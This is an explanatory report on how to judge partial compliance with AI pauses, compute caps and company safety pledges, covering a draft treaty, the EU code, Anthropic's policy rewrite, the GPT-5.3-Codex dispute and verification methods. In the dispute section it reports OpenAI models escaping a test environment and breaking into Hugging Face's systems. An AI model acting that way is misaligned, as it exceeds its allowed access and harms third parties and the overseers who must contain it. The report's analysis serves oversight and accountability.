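# Interpreting partial compliance with AI development agreements

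## Pauses, compute limits and safety commitments, and what partial compliance means

An AI development agreement is a promise by companies or governments to limit how they build artificial intelligence. They may promise to pause the training of new models, to keep training below a stated amount of computation, or to test and secure models before release. Parties often comply only partially, which means they meet some obligations but not others, or meet them late, incompletely or without the promised proof. For example, a laboratory might halt one project but continue another, or a government might open most of its data centres to inspectors but keep one closed. The other parties then have to judge the reason. It could be a technical fault, a disagreement over wording, a legitimate need for secrecy or a plan to cheat, and the sensible response depends on which it is.

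Most of these promises concern computation, because outsiders may be able to measure it. An AI chip is a processor built mainly for the arithmetic that AI models need. A training run is a computation that adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference is using a finished model, for example to answer a question. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second, and the size of a training run in total FLOP. A compute cap limits the computation used in one training run, or the computing power a party may own. A pause is a commitment to stop a stated kind of AI training, testing or release for a time or until a condition is met.

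### Who promises, and to whom

A company's own pause is the loosest commitment, because nobody else is a party to it and the company can end it at any time. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 for safety and security work, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The company later cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common standards, since a laboratory that stops alone loses ground to rivals that do not. Parties to a common standard are tempted to fall slightly short of it for the same reason.

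A voluntary accord adds other signatories and usually a written text. One example is the accord that technology executives signed at the White House in September 2026, which The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes as mainly self-regulation. A signatory that falls short may lose standing with the others but breaks no law.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is the main example of a code backed by law. A company can decline to sign, but the duties the code spells out come from the EU's AI Act, so a company that declines has to show compliance some other way. The European Commission can demand documents and impose fines.

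In a treaty, states bind themselves and agree to control the companies on their territory. A treaty can cover a case that the other instruments handle badly, where a government is the developer or protects the developer. But no authority stands above the parties, so they check one another, directly or through a body they set up, and decide among themselves how to respond when one of them falls short.

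### What states had agreed by December 2026

No binding pause or compute cap between states existed at the start of December 2026. According to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the US and Chinese governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation. After President Trump's November meeting with President Xi, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that Trump had declared that the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI.

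The two governments do have a dialogue. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported the agreement in late September ("super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's name for AI). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. Each promises an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel between the two governments for AI incidents. The White House text schedules the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese State Council's text schedules it "in November 2026", so a meeting in October would have complied only with the White House text. This difference matters little here, but a similar discrepancy in the text of a compute cap could matter a good deal.

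On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Afterwards, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

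The agreement to keep humans in charge of military AI is the nearest thing to a substantive AI commitment to come out of the 2026 talks, but VOA found that the written statements released afterward do not contain it. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and both still have to settle which operations count as major military actions and how much human participation is enough, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) is broader and vaguer, with Xi urging both sides to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. If either army automated half of its targeting decisions, nobody could say how much of the commitment it had kept.

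None of these reported commitments limits training. The summit brought pledges of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Talks in wider forums have moved no faster. Scores of countries agreed in November to spend two more years on a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons but accepted no binding rules, according to Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

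The following limits on AI development are only proposals, so nobody can yet comply with them, even partly. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft moratorium with principles borrowed from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a pause of perhaps ten years. Two of them explained to Nautilus that chip makers would stop producing chips capable of training frontier models and produce inference-only chips instead. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, with a first threshold that depends on whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

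### A draft treaty with numbers in it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that regards superintelligent AI as an extinction risk, has produced a much fuller text. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. They concede that the political will for it does not exist, and they call their numbers best guesses. They also sketch six stages that might lead to the agreement and beyond it. Secure communication channels between American and Chinese officials belong to the second stage and negotiations on training limits to the third, so by that measure the incident channel of 2026 is an early step.

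The draft is a useful example because its obligations are precise enough to tell when a party has met only some of them. Under Article IV, a party's obligations depend on the size of the training run. Runs below 10^22 FLOP carry no obligations. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the party must report the run in advance, with the training code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve it in writing at the site. Runs above 10^24 FLOP are banned unless the coalition's technical body grants an exception. Further training of models that predate the treaty has a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the ban would have applied to it.

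Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but they use computation as a proxy because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for two years, a permitted training run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what once took nine times as much computation. A party could then stay within the limit and still develop the capabilities it was meant to prevent. For this reason the draft also restricts research into better training methods, which is far harder to monitor than hardware.

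The chip rules require even small clusters to sit in a declared facility. They cover any set of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025. Each party has 120 days to find these clusters, consolidate them and file a register with locations, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. It must update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before it moves any chips. The limit of 16 follows from the FLOP thresholds. At half their peak speed in a low-precision number format, 16 H100s reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but take two years to reach 10^24.

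Inside the declared facilities, the monitors may use inspectors, cameras, power readings and reruns of declared work. If they still cannot get enough assurance, the party must switch the chips off, so doubt counts against the inspected party. The drafters chose to let existing chips keep running, and they acknowledge the worry that this leaves a short breakout time, which is the time a party needs to gain a significant forbidden advantage once it starts to violate the agreement.

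Article XI covers "ambiguous situations" as well as possible non-compliance. A party with a concern notifies the other, which must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within 5 days (the Chemical Weapons Convention allows 10). If this doesn't resolve the concern, the complaint goes to an Executive Council, which can order a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of a suspected site. The host then has 24 hours to open the site, and no party has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. If the Council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, make the party give up hardware or call for sanctions. The most severe responses are "protective actions": cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware.

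The Council approves challenge inspections by consensus, and it begins with only two members, the United States and China, the parties that matter most. Either could therefore block a quick inspection of itself. The draft partly compensates by letting both run their own intelligence efforts and giving both unfiltered access to all of the technical body's information.

Under one clause, AI development that exceeds the limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", so the accusing party does not have to prove a motive. The same presumption applies to a company that exceeded a threshold by accident and to a secret state programme, which seems a large drawback to accept for convenience. Elsewhere the drafters clearly expect milder cases, because a party that discovers an oversized run on its territory must halt and report it. A state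 that does so has failed to prevent the run but has met its duty to report it.

### Four ways to fall short

The state that admits a violation has met one obligation but missed another. Partial compliance can vary in which obligations a party meets, and the party can choose them deliberately. Under the MIRI draft, a state might register every chip cluster but still let a laboratory continue forbidden research into more efficient training methods.

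A party can also meet only part of a single obligation. Suppose a state has 100 clusters above the size limit and moves 90 of them into declared facilities. How close this comes to full compliance depends on how large the other ten are.

Late filing matters more for AI hardware than it does under many treaties, where a state that filed its register on day 170 instead of day 120 would face little more than a formal complaint. A cluster of 10,000 H100s working at half their peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second passes the draft's 10^24 FLOP limit in under three days, so a state could complete about twenty forbidden runs during the fifty-day delay. But the delay could also mean that an overworked ministry needed more time to count its chips.

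The remaining dimension of compliance is proof. A state might report a planned run of 10^23 FLOP, well within the permitted range, but refuse to let anyone see the training data. Even if the run is exactly as described, the draft makes insufficient access a ground for refusing permission, because the parties agreed to demonstrate their compliance as well as to comply.

These dimensions cannot sensibly be combined into a single score, because a party that is late with everything but hides nothing poses a different problem from one that is punctual and thorough but does not disclose one building.

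What looks like partial compliance may be full compliance with a narrower promise. Suppose two companies both stop work on their largest model but keep training a small one. An observer who watches only their data centres would see the same activity at both. But the first company had promised to pause training of its most capable models, so it has complied fully, while the second had promised to pause all training, so it has complied only in part.

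Many real pauses and proposals are narrow by design. OpenAI's September pause, as Anews describes it, covered the company's most capable models. An open letter of March 2023 asked laboratories to pause training for at least six months only on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The inference-only chip proposal would stop frontier training for years while people kept using existing models. Critics may be right that any of these is too weak, but a weak promise is not evidence that anyone broke it. Confusing the two also helps a party that has broken a broad promise, because it can take credit for keeping a narrower one it never made.

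### States A and B

An invented case will make the later steps concrete. All of its numbers are illustrative, and neither state stands for a real one.

States A and B agree not to carry out any training run larger than 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the limit in the MIRI draft. Each must also declare its chip clusters, report its large training runs and hand over usage logs, which record when the chips in each declared cluster were working and how hard. A is the inspecting party and B is the inspected party; the AI literature also calls them the Verifier and the Prover. In a full treaty each state would play both roles, but it is enough here to follow A's inspection of B.

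B declares five clusters, each with 20,000 chips. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly that of an H100, so each cluster peaks at 2 × 10^19 FLOP per second. B reports one training run, which lasted 100 days on the first cluster. It hands over usage logs for four of the clusters and nothing for the fifth.

B has named its facilities, reported a run and supplied most of its logs. The cluster with missing logs may have been idle for the whole period, used to answer customers' questions, which the cap allows, or used to train a model far above the limit. A therefore has an ambiguous finding, meaning evidence that fits both compliance and violation. Declaring a violation would be a false alarm if B complied, but dropping the matter may give B time to finish a forbidden run.

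## Establishing what was promised

State A holds usage logs for four of State B's five declared clusters. Before asking what the fifth cluster was doing, A should establish what B agreed to provide. Nothing A has seen contradicts B's declaration of its clusters or its report of a training run. If the fifth log is due, B has missed its logging obligation for one of the five clusters, however it used the chips. Only the finding on the cap on training run size is ambiguous. A would risk a false alarm by accusing B of exceeding that cap, but not by telling B that it owes a log.

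To reach separate verdicts like these, A has to settle six points about each obligation: who must act, what they must do or refrain from doing, what the obligation covers, when it is due, what it exempts and what counts as proof. The table applies these points to the invented cap.

| Element | What A and B agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | States A and B | Whether B answers for a company of its own that trains a model in a third country |
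| Act | Carrying out a training run | Whether further training of a finished model is a new run |
| Scope | Runs larger than 10^26 FLOP | Whether two runs on the same model add up |
| Deadline | No date for the logs | When a missing log becomes a late one |
| Exceptions | Using finished models | Whether B may use a finished model to produce training data for the next |
| Proof | Usage logs for each declared cluster | Whether a log that B compiled itself is enough |

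Any of the open points can decide whether a party has complied. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that B trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, stops for a month and then trains the same model with another 6 × 10^25. B has complied if the runs count separately, but has exceeded the cap by a fifth if they are added together. A and B would do well to settle this before either has a model at stake, because afterwards each will prefer the reading that suits it.

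### Scoring the White House commitments of 2023

Real pledges often leave most of these points open, so whoever judges them has to fill the gaps. In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen AI companies, and Apple added its name in July 2024. The commitments included testing models with simulated attacks and protecting model weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could copy), but they did not define what would count as keeping them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) wrote their own criteria and used them to score all sixteen companies.

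Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes/no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the original text, which gave 480 company-indicator pairs. Two of them scored every pair independently and agreed on 363, about three quarters. The whole group then discussed the rest. They counted only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024 and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They plausibly attribute much of the initial disagreement to the wording of the commitments. For example, the companies had promised to empower their trust and safety teams. A company earned the point if it identified such a team and documented that the team had adequate resources or authority, and only Google and Inflection did. Under an equally reasonable test, ten companies might have earned the point, or none.

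OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83%, the highest score. Apple met four, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 53%, although the abstract that Wang and colleagues published in conference proceedings gives 52%. These averages weight every indicator equally, so public reporting, which has seven indicators, counts more than three times as much as rewards for outsiders who report flaws, which have two. Weighting the eight commitments equally lowers the average to 49%.

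The lowest score was for the security of model weights, with an average of 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results section. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which is among eleven companies listed at zero in the text but has full marks in the detailed scores. Perhaps someone decided that the commitment did not apply to Palantir and so counted it as met. The paper did this with watermarking, where the average reached 92% partly because many companies make no image or audio models and so had nothing to watermark. An obligation that does not apply needs its own category, because counting it as either kept or missed distorts the score.

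A zero means that the search found insufficient public evidence of compliance, which does not prove a breach. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven and scored zero on all of them. Weight security is the clearest example, since publishing the details of a defence can weaken it. But for each of the three weight security indicators, at least one company had disclosed enough to earn it, so companies could safely disclose something. A zero on the public reporting commitment is much stronger evidence of a breach, because the company had promised to publish the missing document.

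A point does not prove that a company fully complied. Meta's partnerships with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but companies would have wanted to advertise these anyway.

Even the scope of the pledge depended on when a company signed. The July 2023 commitments covered models more powerful than any then released, including GPT-4. In September, when eight more companies signed, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. A company that trailed the field would have had few obligations under the July wording until it overtook GPT-4, but the September wording covered its next flagship however weak it was. Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model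 in both cases.

The companies judged their own compliance by looser standards. Meta claimed to have kept its promise to share information with other companies and governments by publishing material about its models. Wang and colleagues gave no credit for that, because they took sharing to mean more than public disclosure. They recommend that future commitments specify a goal and what evidence would be enough to show it was reached, fit the company's actual role, and require companies to report what they did. The scores reflect what sixteen companies had disclosed at the end of 2024, so they are not a sound basis for ranking the same companies two years later. The recommendations are still useful and apply equally to the White House accord of September 2026.

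### Signing part of the EU code

The EU's code of practice is more precise, but it lets companies choose which of its three chapters to sign. The chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the AI Act's transparency and copyright requirements.

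The Act's copyright rules bind xAI even though it did not sign the code's copyright chapter. An auditor therefore has no basis for marking xAI down for ignoring the two chapters it did not sign, but would miss a legal duty by leaving copyright out altogether. The record needs separate entries for the code and the Act.

In guidance for companies considering whether to sign the code, the European Commission acknowledged that some measures, such as those on cybersecurity, take time to put in place. If signatories do not implement everything immediately after signing, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises the code, "will not necessarily consider them to have broken their commitments" and will instead assume good faith and help them catch up.

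This rule is sensible for the first months, but the guidance sets no end date. The reason given for patience is that the code, which appeared in July 2025, was new. A company that signed that month and still had gaps in December 2026 could hardly rely on that reason.

The law has firmer dates. The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine those providers since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The code does not suspend the Act, so since August 2026 a signatory that lags behind on a chapter could in principle be fined for missing the duty that the chapter was meant to satisfy, even if it has the AI Office's goodwill. Signatories do get lighter supervision. The Commission concentrates on whether they follow the code, while it may ask other companies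 more often for information and access to their models.

A signatory may withdraw at any time. When the AI Office updates the code, it will invite companies to sign the new version, so two companies listed as signatories could eventually have different commitments.

### Rewriting a promise

Anthropic changed its best-known promise in February 2026. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) had linked levels of AI capability to safeguards. For example, a model able to help someone make biological weapons would need stricter protection against misuse and theft. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the safeguards could not keep up. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, contains no such commitment.

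Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change when it announced the new version. Its capability thresholds were ambiguous, because tests could not settle whether a model had crossed them. The political climate had moved towards competitiveness and away from safety rules. Some of the strongest safeguards might also be impossible for a company acting alone, and Anthropic cited a RAND report that calls the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". The new policy separates what Anthropic will do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also promises a risk report every three to six months and a public roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic describes as non-binding.

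Writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. They also describe an "escape clause" in a footnote to the older policy, which meant that the pause had always been conditional on paper. At first the clause covered only an extreme emergency. From the policy's second version on, it allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection.

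Many people had understood the policy as a binding commitment to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it was easy to get that impression and that Anthropic is responsible for it. One commenter replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. A fair record would include the text and the assurances separately, because the text determines whether Anthropic broke its policy, but people who relied on the assurances have a real complaint even if it did not.

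Revising a promise is not a breach if the promise allowed revision and the party revised it before the old obligation fell due. Anthropic had always reserved the right to update the policy, and it maintains that it did so before reaching the higher levels. But the timing was close. One threshold concerned a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to set out how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. In its log of the policy's versions, Anthropic (2026) recorded on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only a higher one.

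Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered related issues, so the timing doesn't prove evasion. Still, a party invites more suspicion by removing a condition when it can barely tell whether the condition applies than by removing it years ahead.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that the company is "basically giving up on hard commitments". Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will cite the change to excuse weakening their own policies. Both nevertheless came to view the rewrite more favourably, partly because they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. That is a good argument for candour, but the change makes Anthropic's compliance harder for outsiders to check. They could in principle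 have verified whether Anthropic paused when it said it would, whereas Anthropic largely grades its own progress on the roadmap.

A party can also miss an obligation and then relax it. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and in the same update it extended the interval to six months. The evaluations were late under the rule in force at the time, even though they would have met the new one. In May 2025, the month it activated its stricter safeguards, Anthropic amended a footnote so that the matching security standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. It called this a minor revision. By the end of May 2026 the policy had reached version 3.3, the fourth version in just over three months. Anyone judging the company's conduct needs the text that applied on the day in question.

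### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gave legal weight to the safety frameworks that AI companies write for themselves. The law requires major AI companies to publish a framework and follow it, and prohibits misleading statements about compliance, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). Within weeks, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required.

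The argument concerns one row of a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The table lists, for each dangerous capability, the risk it creates and the safeguards OpenAI will require. For models with "High" cybersecurity capability, the safeguards include protection against misalignment, meaning a model that deceives its developers or works against them, whenever OpenAI uses the model internally on a large scale. The safeguards column adds no further condition, but the risk column describes the danger as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

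OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity. In a note in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI called its wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy. It had no evidence that this model did.

The plain reading favours the Midas Project, because the condition does not appear in the column that lists the requirements. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, which predates the dispute, read the row the same way, though it added "probably". OpenAI's interpretation has some support, since elsewhere the framework lists a report on misalignment safeguards as the planned response to long-range autonomy in a model with High capabilities. But OpenAI wrote the table alone and could have corrected it before the release. Courts in many countries interpret an unclear contract term against the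 party that drafted it, and the same approach seems right for a company's own pledge.

Compliance is also hard to prove under OpenAI's interpretation, because the company concedes that it has no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. In the same document, it classified the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability. If it had applied the same standard to autonomy, it might have had to put the safeguards in place even under its own interpretation.

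It is not even clear which document SB 53 covered. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI designates that document as its framework under the Californian law and describes the separate Preparedness Framework as its own approach, which can go beyond legal requirements. If this arrangement already applied in February, breaching the disputed table would have broken a pledge but not necessarily violated SB 53. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. The state attorney general's office declined to confirm or deny any investigation.

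The dispute resumed in July after OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The founder of the Midas Project argued in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) that these models clearly had long-range autonomy, so OpenAI owed the safeguards even on its own interpretation. This argument is stronger than the one in February, but it concerns later models, so it cannot show what GPT-5.3-Codex could do.

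Several experts also argued that the models had reached the framework's "Critical" level, at which OpenAI promised to halt further development. One route to that level requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the Midas Project's founder admitted that the break-in might not meet this requirement. The other route requires a model to devise and carry out a new attack strategy against a well-defended target, given only a general goal, and does not include the phrase "of all severity levels". OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models had reached the Critical level.

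The duty to halt lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" adequate safeguards, so on a literal reading the company could resume development once it had written the standard. But a separate passage of the framework requires safeguards to actually be in place during the development of a Critical model. Anyone who quotes only the promise to halt, or only the condition for ending it, would misstate the obligation.

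### Material breach

Once the parties know what one of them promised and failed to do, the others may ask whether the shortfall is serious enough to free them from their own obligations. Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a material breach as either a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not permit or the violation of a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose of the treaty". In a treaty between two states, a material breach by one entitles the other to terminate the treaty or suspend all or part of it.

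The rules for larger treaties are more restrictive. The other parties can suspend or terminate the treaty by unanimous agreement, and a state that the breach specially affects can suspend it between itself and the violator. Any party can suspend its own performance if the breach radically changes the position of every party. A breach of a compute cap among several AI powers would probably meet that last condition, since one secret training run could put every compliant state at a disadvantage.

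The test depends on how important the violated provision is, regardless of the size of the violation. If B exceeded the cap by even 1%, it would have violated the agreement's central provision. The missing log is harder to classify. A could argue that the logs are essential because a cap that nobody can check gives no assurance. B could reply that the agreement's purpose is to prevent large training runs, and that the logs are only a means to that end. The parties could avoid this dispute by listing the essential provisions in the treaty, since Article 60 leaves a treaty's own rules on breach in force.

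Even a clear material breach does not end a treaty automatically. The injured state normally has to notify the other parties and wait at least three months for objections, except in cases of special urgency. At half its peak speed, B's fifth cluster would need about 116 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, so most of a forbidden run could take place during the wait.

China is a party to the Convention. The United States signed but never ratified it, though Washington accepts many of its provisions as customary law. The Convention covers only written agreements, so it would not govern the understanding on military AI that Trump and Xi reached in November 2026 if, as it appears, they never wrote it down. Unwritten agreements between states can still be binding, but their content is much harder to prove.

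Article 60 does not cover company pledges, because the Convention applies to agreements between states. Companies made the 2023 commitments to a government, the EU code depends on EU law, and Anthropic published its policy without making an agreement with anyone. If OpenAI fails to apply a safeguard, Anthropic gains no right under treaty law to drop one of its own, but it doesn't need that right because it can revise its policy. The escape clause in its older policy worked rather like Article 60, except that Anthropic alone would have decided whether a competitor's conduct justified using it.

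## Measuring how much was done

State A now knows what State B owes and has to find out how much B has done. Most of the evidence comes from B's own declarations, so A needs to check whether they are both correct and complete. B could report one training run accurately and still omit a second run on the fifth cluster.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) turns these two questions into four claims for an inspecting party to confirm. It starts from a framework of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, and covers only work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. B's clusters of 20,000 chips fall well within that range. The first two claims in the table concern correctness, and the last two concern completeness.

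| Claim to confirm | In B's case | What A has so far |
|---|---|---|
| Declared work happened as described | The 100-day run took place as B reported it | B's report and the first cluster's log |
| Declared work followed the rules | The run stayed within 10^26 FLOP | An estimate with a margin of error |
| Declared clusters did no undeclared work | No cluster carried out a second large run | Logs for four of the five clusters |
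| No large clusters exist outside the declaration | B has no sixth cluster | B's word |

Each claim corresponds to a way of cheating. A party could misdescribe its work, declare work that breaks the rules and hope nobody notices, use declared chips for something else, or keep chips that nobody has counted. A rational cheater will choose the method with the lowest risk of discovery, so Baker and colleagues argue that the overall chance of detection is roughly that of the weakest check. If A had a 90% chance of spotting a false report but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden cluster, B could expect to get away with a forbidden run four times in five. The rule is approximate, because the violation that is easiest to hide may also be the most expensive, and small violations of several kinds can add up to a large one. Still, it explains why having four of the five logs doesn't make A 80% sure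 that B complied.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues group the available methods into six layers, three that are technical and three that depend on people. Each layer, if fully built, could support all four claims on its own.

The first technical layer is inside the chips. Secure boot lets a chip run only approved system software, which could keep signed records of the chip's work. A related feature, Confidential Computing, could let A test B's model without seeing its parameters and let B confirm that only the result came out. This layer offers the clearest view of what chips are doing, but A would have to trust the hardware, and B might have to replace chips whose security is too weak. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted a version of Confidential Computing with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that works on privacy technology. Baker and colleagues expect that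 skilled attackers could defeat the versions now on the market.

The second layer is network taps, devices that copy the data passing between chips so that analysts can compare it with the declared work. The third is sensors that record physical quantities such as power consumption. A could use this data to estimate how much computation a cluster did, then rerun samples of the declared work to check whether that work accounts for the total. Engineers could add some versions of the taps and sensors to existing chips, but the analysis would need a small computing cluster that both A and B trust.

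The other three layers are national intelligence, whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff. They have long precedents and need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work. The success of a whistleblower programme depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Intelligence agencies can act without B's consent, though A may find it hard to show third parties what it knows.

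Only the personnel layers could provide some assurance now. Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until much more research and development is done. Their working paper had not been formally peer reviewed, and they based their assessment on published work and 18 expert interviews. But Scher and Thiergart (2024) had already reached a similar conclusion in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They found that most of the mechanisms they reviewed needed years of development, although physical access could often substitute for them. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately.

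This is a problem for a numerical cap. An engineer might tell A that B ran a secret training project, but would rarely know whether it used 0.9 or 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The methods that could measure the difference are not ready.

Combining layers helps if they fail for different reasons. Two independent layers that each catch half of all violations will together catch three quarters. They will also produce more false alarms. If each wrongly flags a compliant party 5% of the time, at least one will do so almost 10% of the time. The layers may also be less independent than they look. If one ministry compiles the logs and chooses which engineers A may interview, the interviews add little to what A can learn from the logs.

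### Chip caps, run caps and pauses

The evidence A needs depends on the kind of promise. A cap on owned chips limits a stock, so inspectors can count the chips on a given day without learning what they are used for. The difficulty is making sure the count includes every chip. Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centres, because such sites may be hard to find and new methods of distributed training let several smaller sites train a model together.

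To check a cap on run size, A has to know how many chips B used, how fast and how long they ran, and which work belonged to the same run. Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, in which the inspected party shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. Over 100 days, B's five clusters could perform 8.64 × 10^26 FLOP at peak speed, and the cap of 10^26 is 11.6% of that. A therefore has to account for more than 88% of B's declared capacity before it can rule out a second run above the cap. Perfect logs from four clusters cover only 80%, so A needs the fifth log even if B had an innocent reason for withholding it.

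A pause on training prohibits one type of work, so the total amount of computation may reveal very little about compliance. A data centre can run at full speed throughout a pause if it is answering customers' questions. A therefore has to distinguish training from inference, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone could do this reliably if a state was trying to deceive. They see more promise in limiting connections between chips. For example, groups of 128 chips might have fast internal links but only a slow link to the outside, which would be fast enough to deliver text to users but too slow to train a large model across many groups. Later models can also be evidence of a violation. If B's next model is much better than its last one and B cannot explain when it was trained, B may have broken the pause.

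The same observation can be evidence for or against compliance, depending on the promise. A warehouse of unplugged chips could breach an ownership cap without being relevant to a pause. A cluster that works at high speed for months complies with an ownership cap, may or may not comply with a pause, and deserves a close look under a cap on run size.

### How far over the cap is far enough to accuse?

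B's reported run lasted 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, on a cluster with a peak speed of 2 × 10^19 FLOP per second, so it could have used at most 1.73 × 10^26 FLOP. Real training achieves only a share of the peak, called utilisation, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Suppose the logged utilisation was 40%. The run then used 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP, and it would have crossed the cap only if utilisation had been above 58%.

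A may not want to rely on B's log, so suppose it also estimates utilisation from power readings, with a standard error of 5 percentage points, so that about 95% of its estimates fall within 10 points of the truth. (These numbers, like the rest of the example, are illustrative.) If A's estimate is also 40%, it can be fairly confident that this run was below the cap, because a run at the cap would give a reading that low less than once in 5,000 times. The exact odds depend on a bell curve that may not describe rare errors well, but the estimate is still well below what a run at the cap would be expected to give.

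An estimate of 61% would be much harder to interpret, because it is above the cap but a compliant run could easily produce it. A has to decide in advance how high an estimate must be before it makes an accusation. This threshold affects both the detection probability, which is the chance that A finds a violation when B has committed one, and the false-alarm rate, which is the chance that A finds a violation when B has complied.

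| True utilisation | Size of run (FLOP) | Accuse above 58% | Accuse above 66% | Accuse above 73% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58%, exactly at the cap | 1.00 × 10^26 | 50% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 62% | 1.07 × 10^26 | 80% | 21% | 1% |
| 70% | 1.21 × 10^26 | over 99% | 79% | 27% |
| 75% | 1.30 × 10^26 | over 99% | 96% | 66% |

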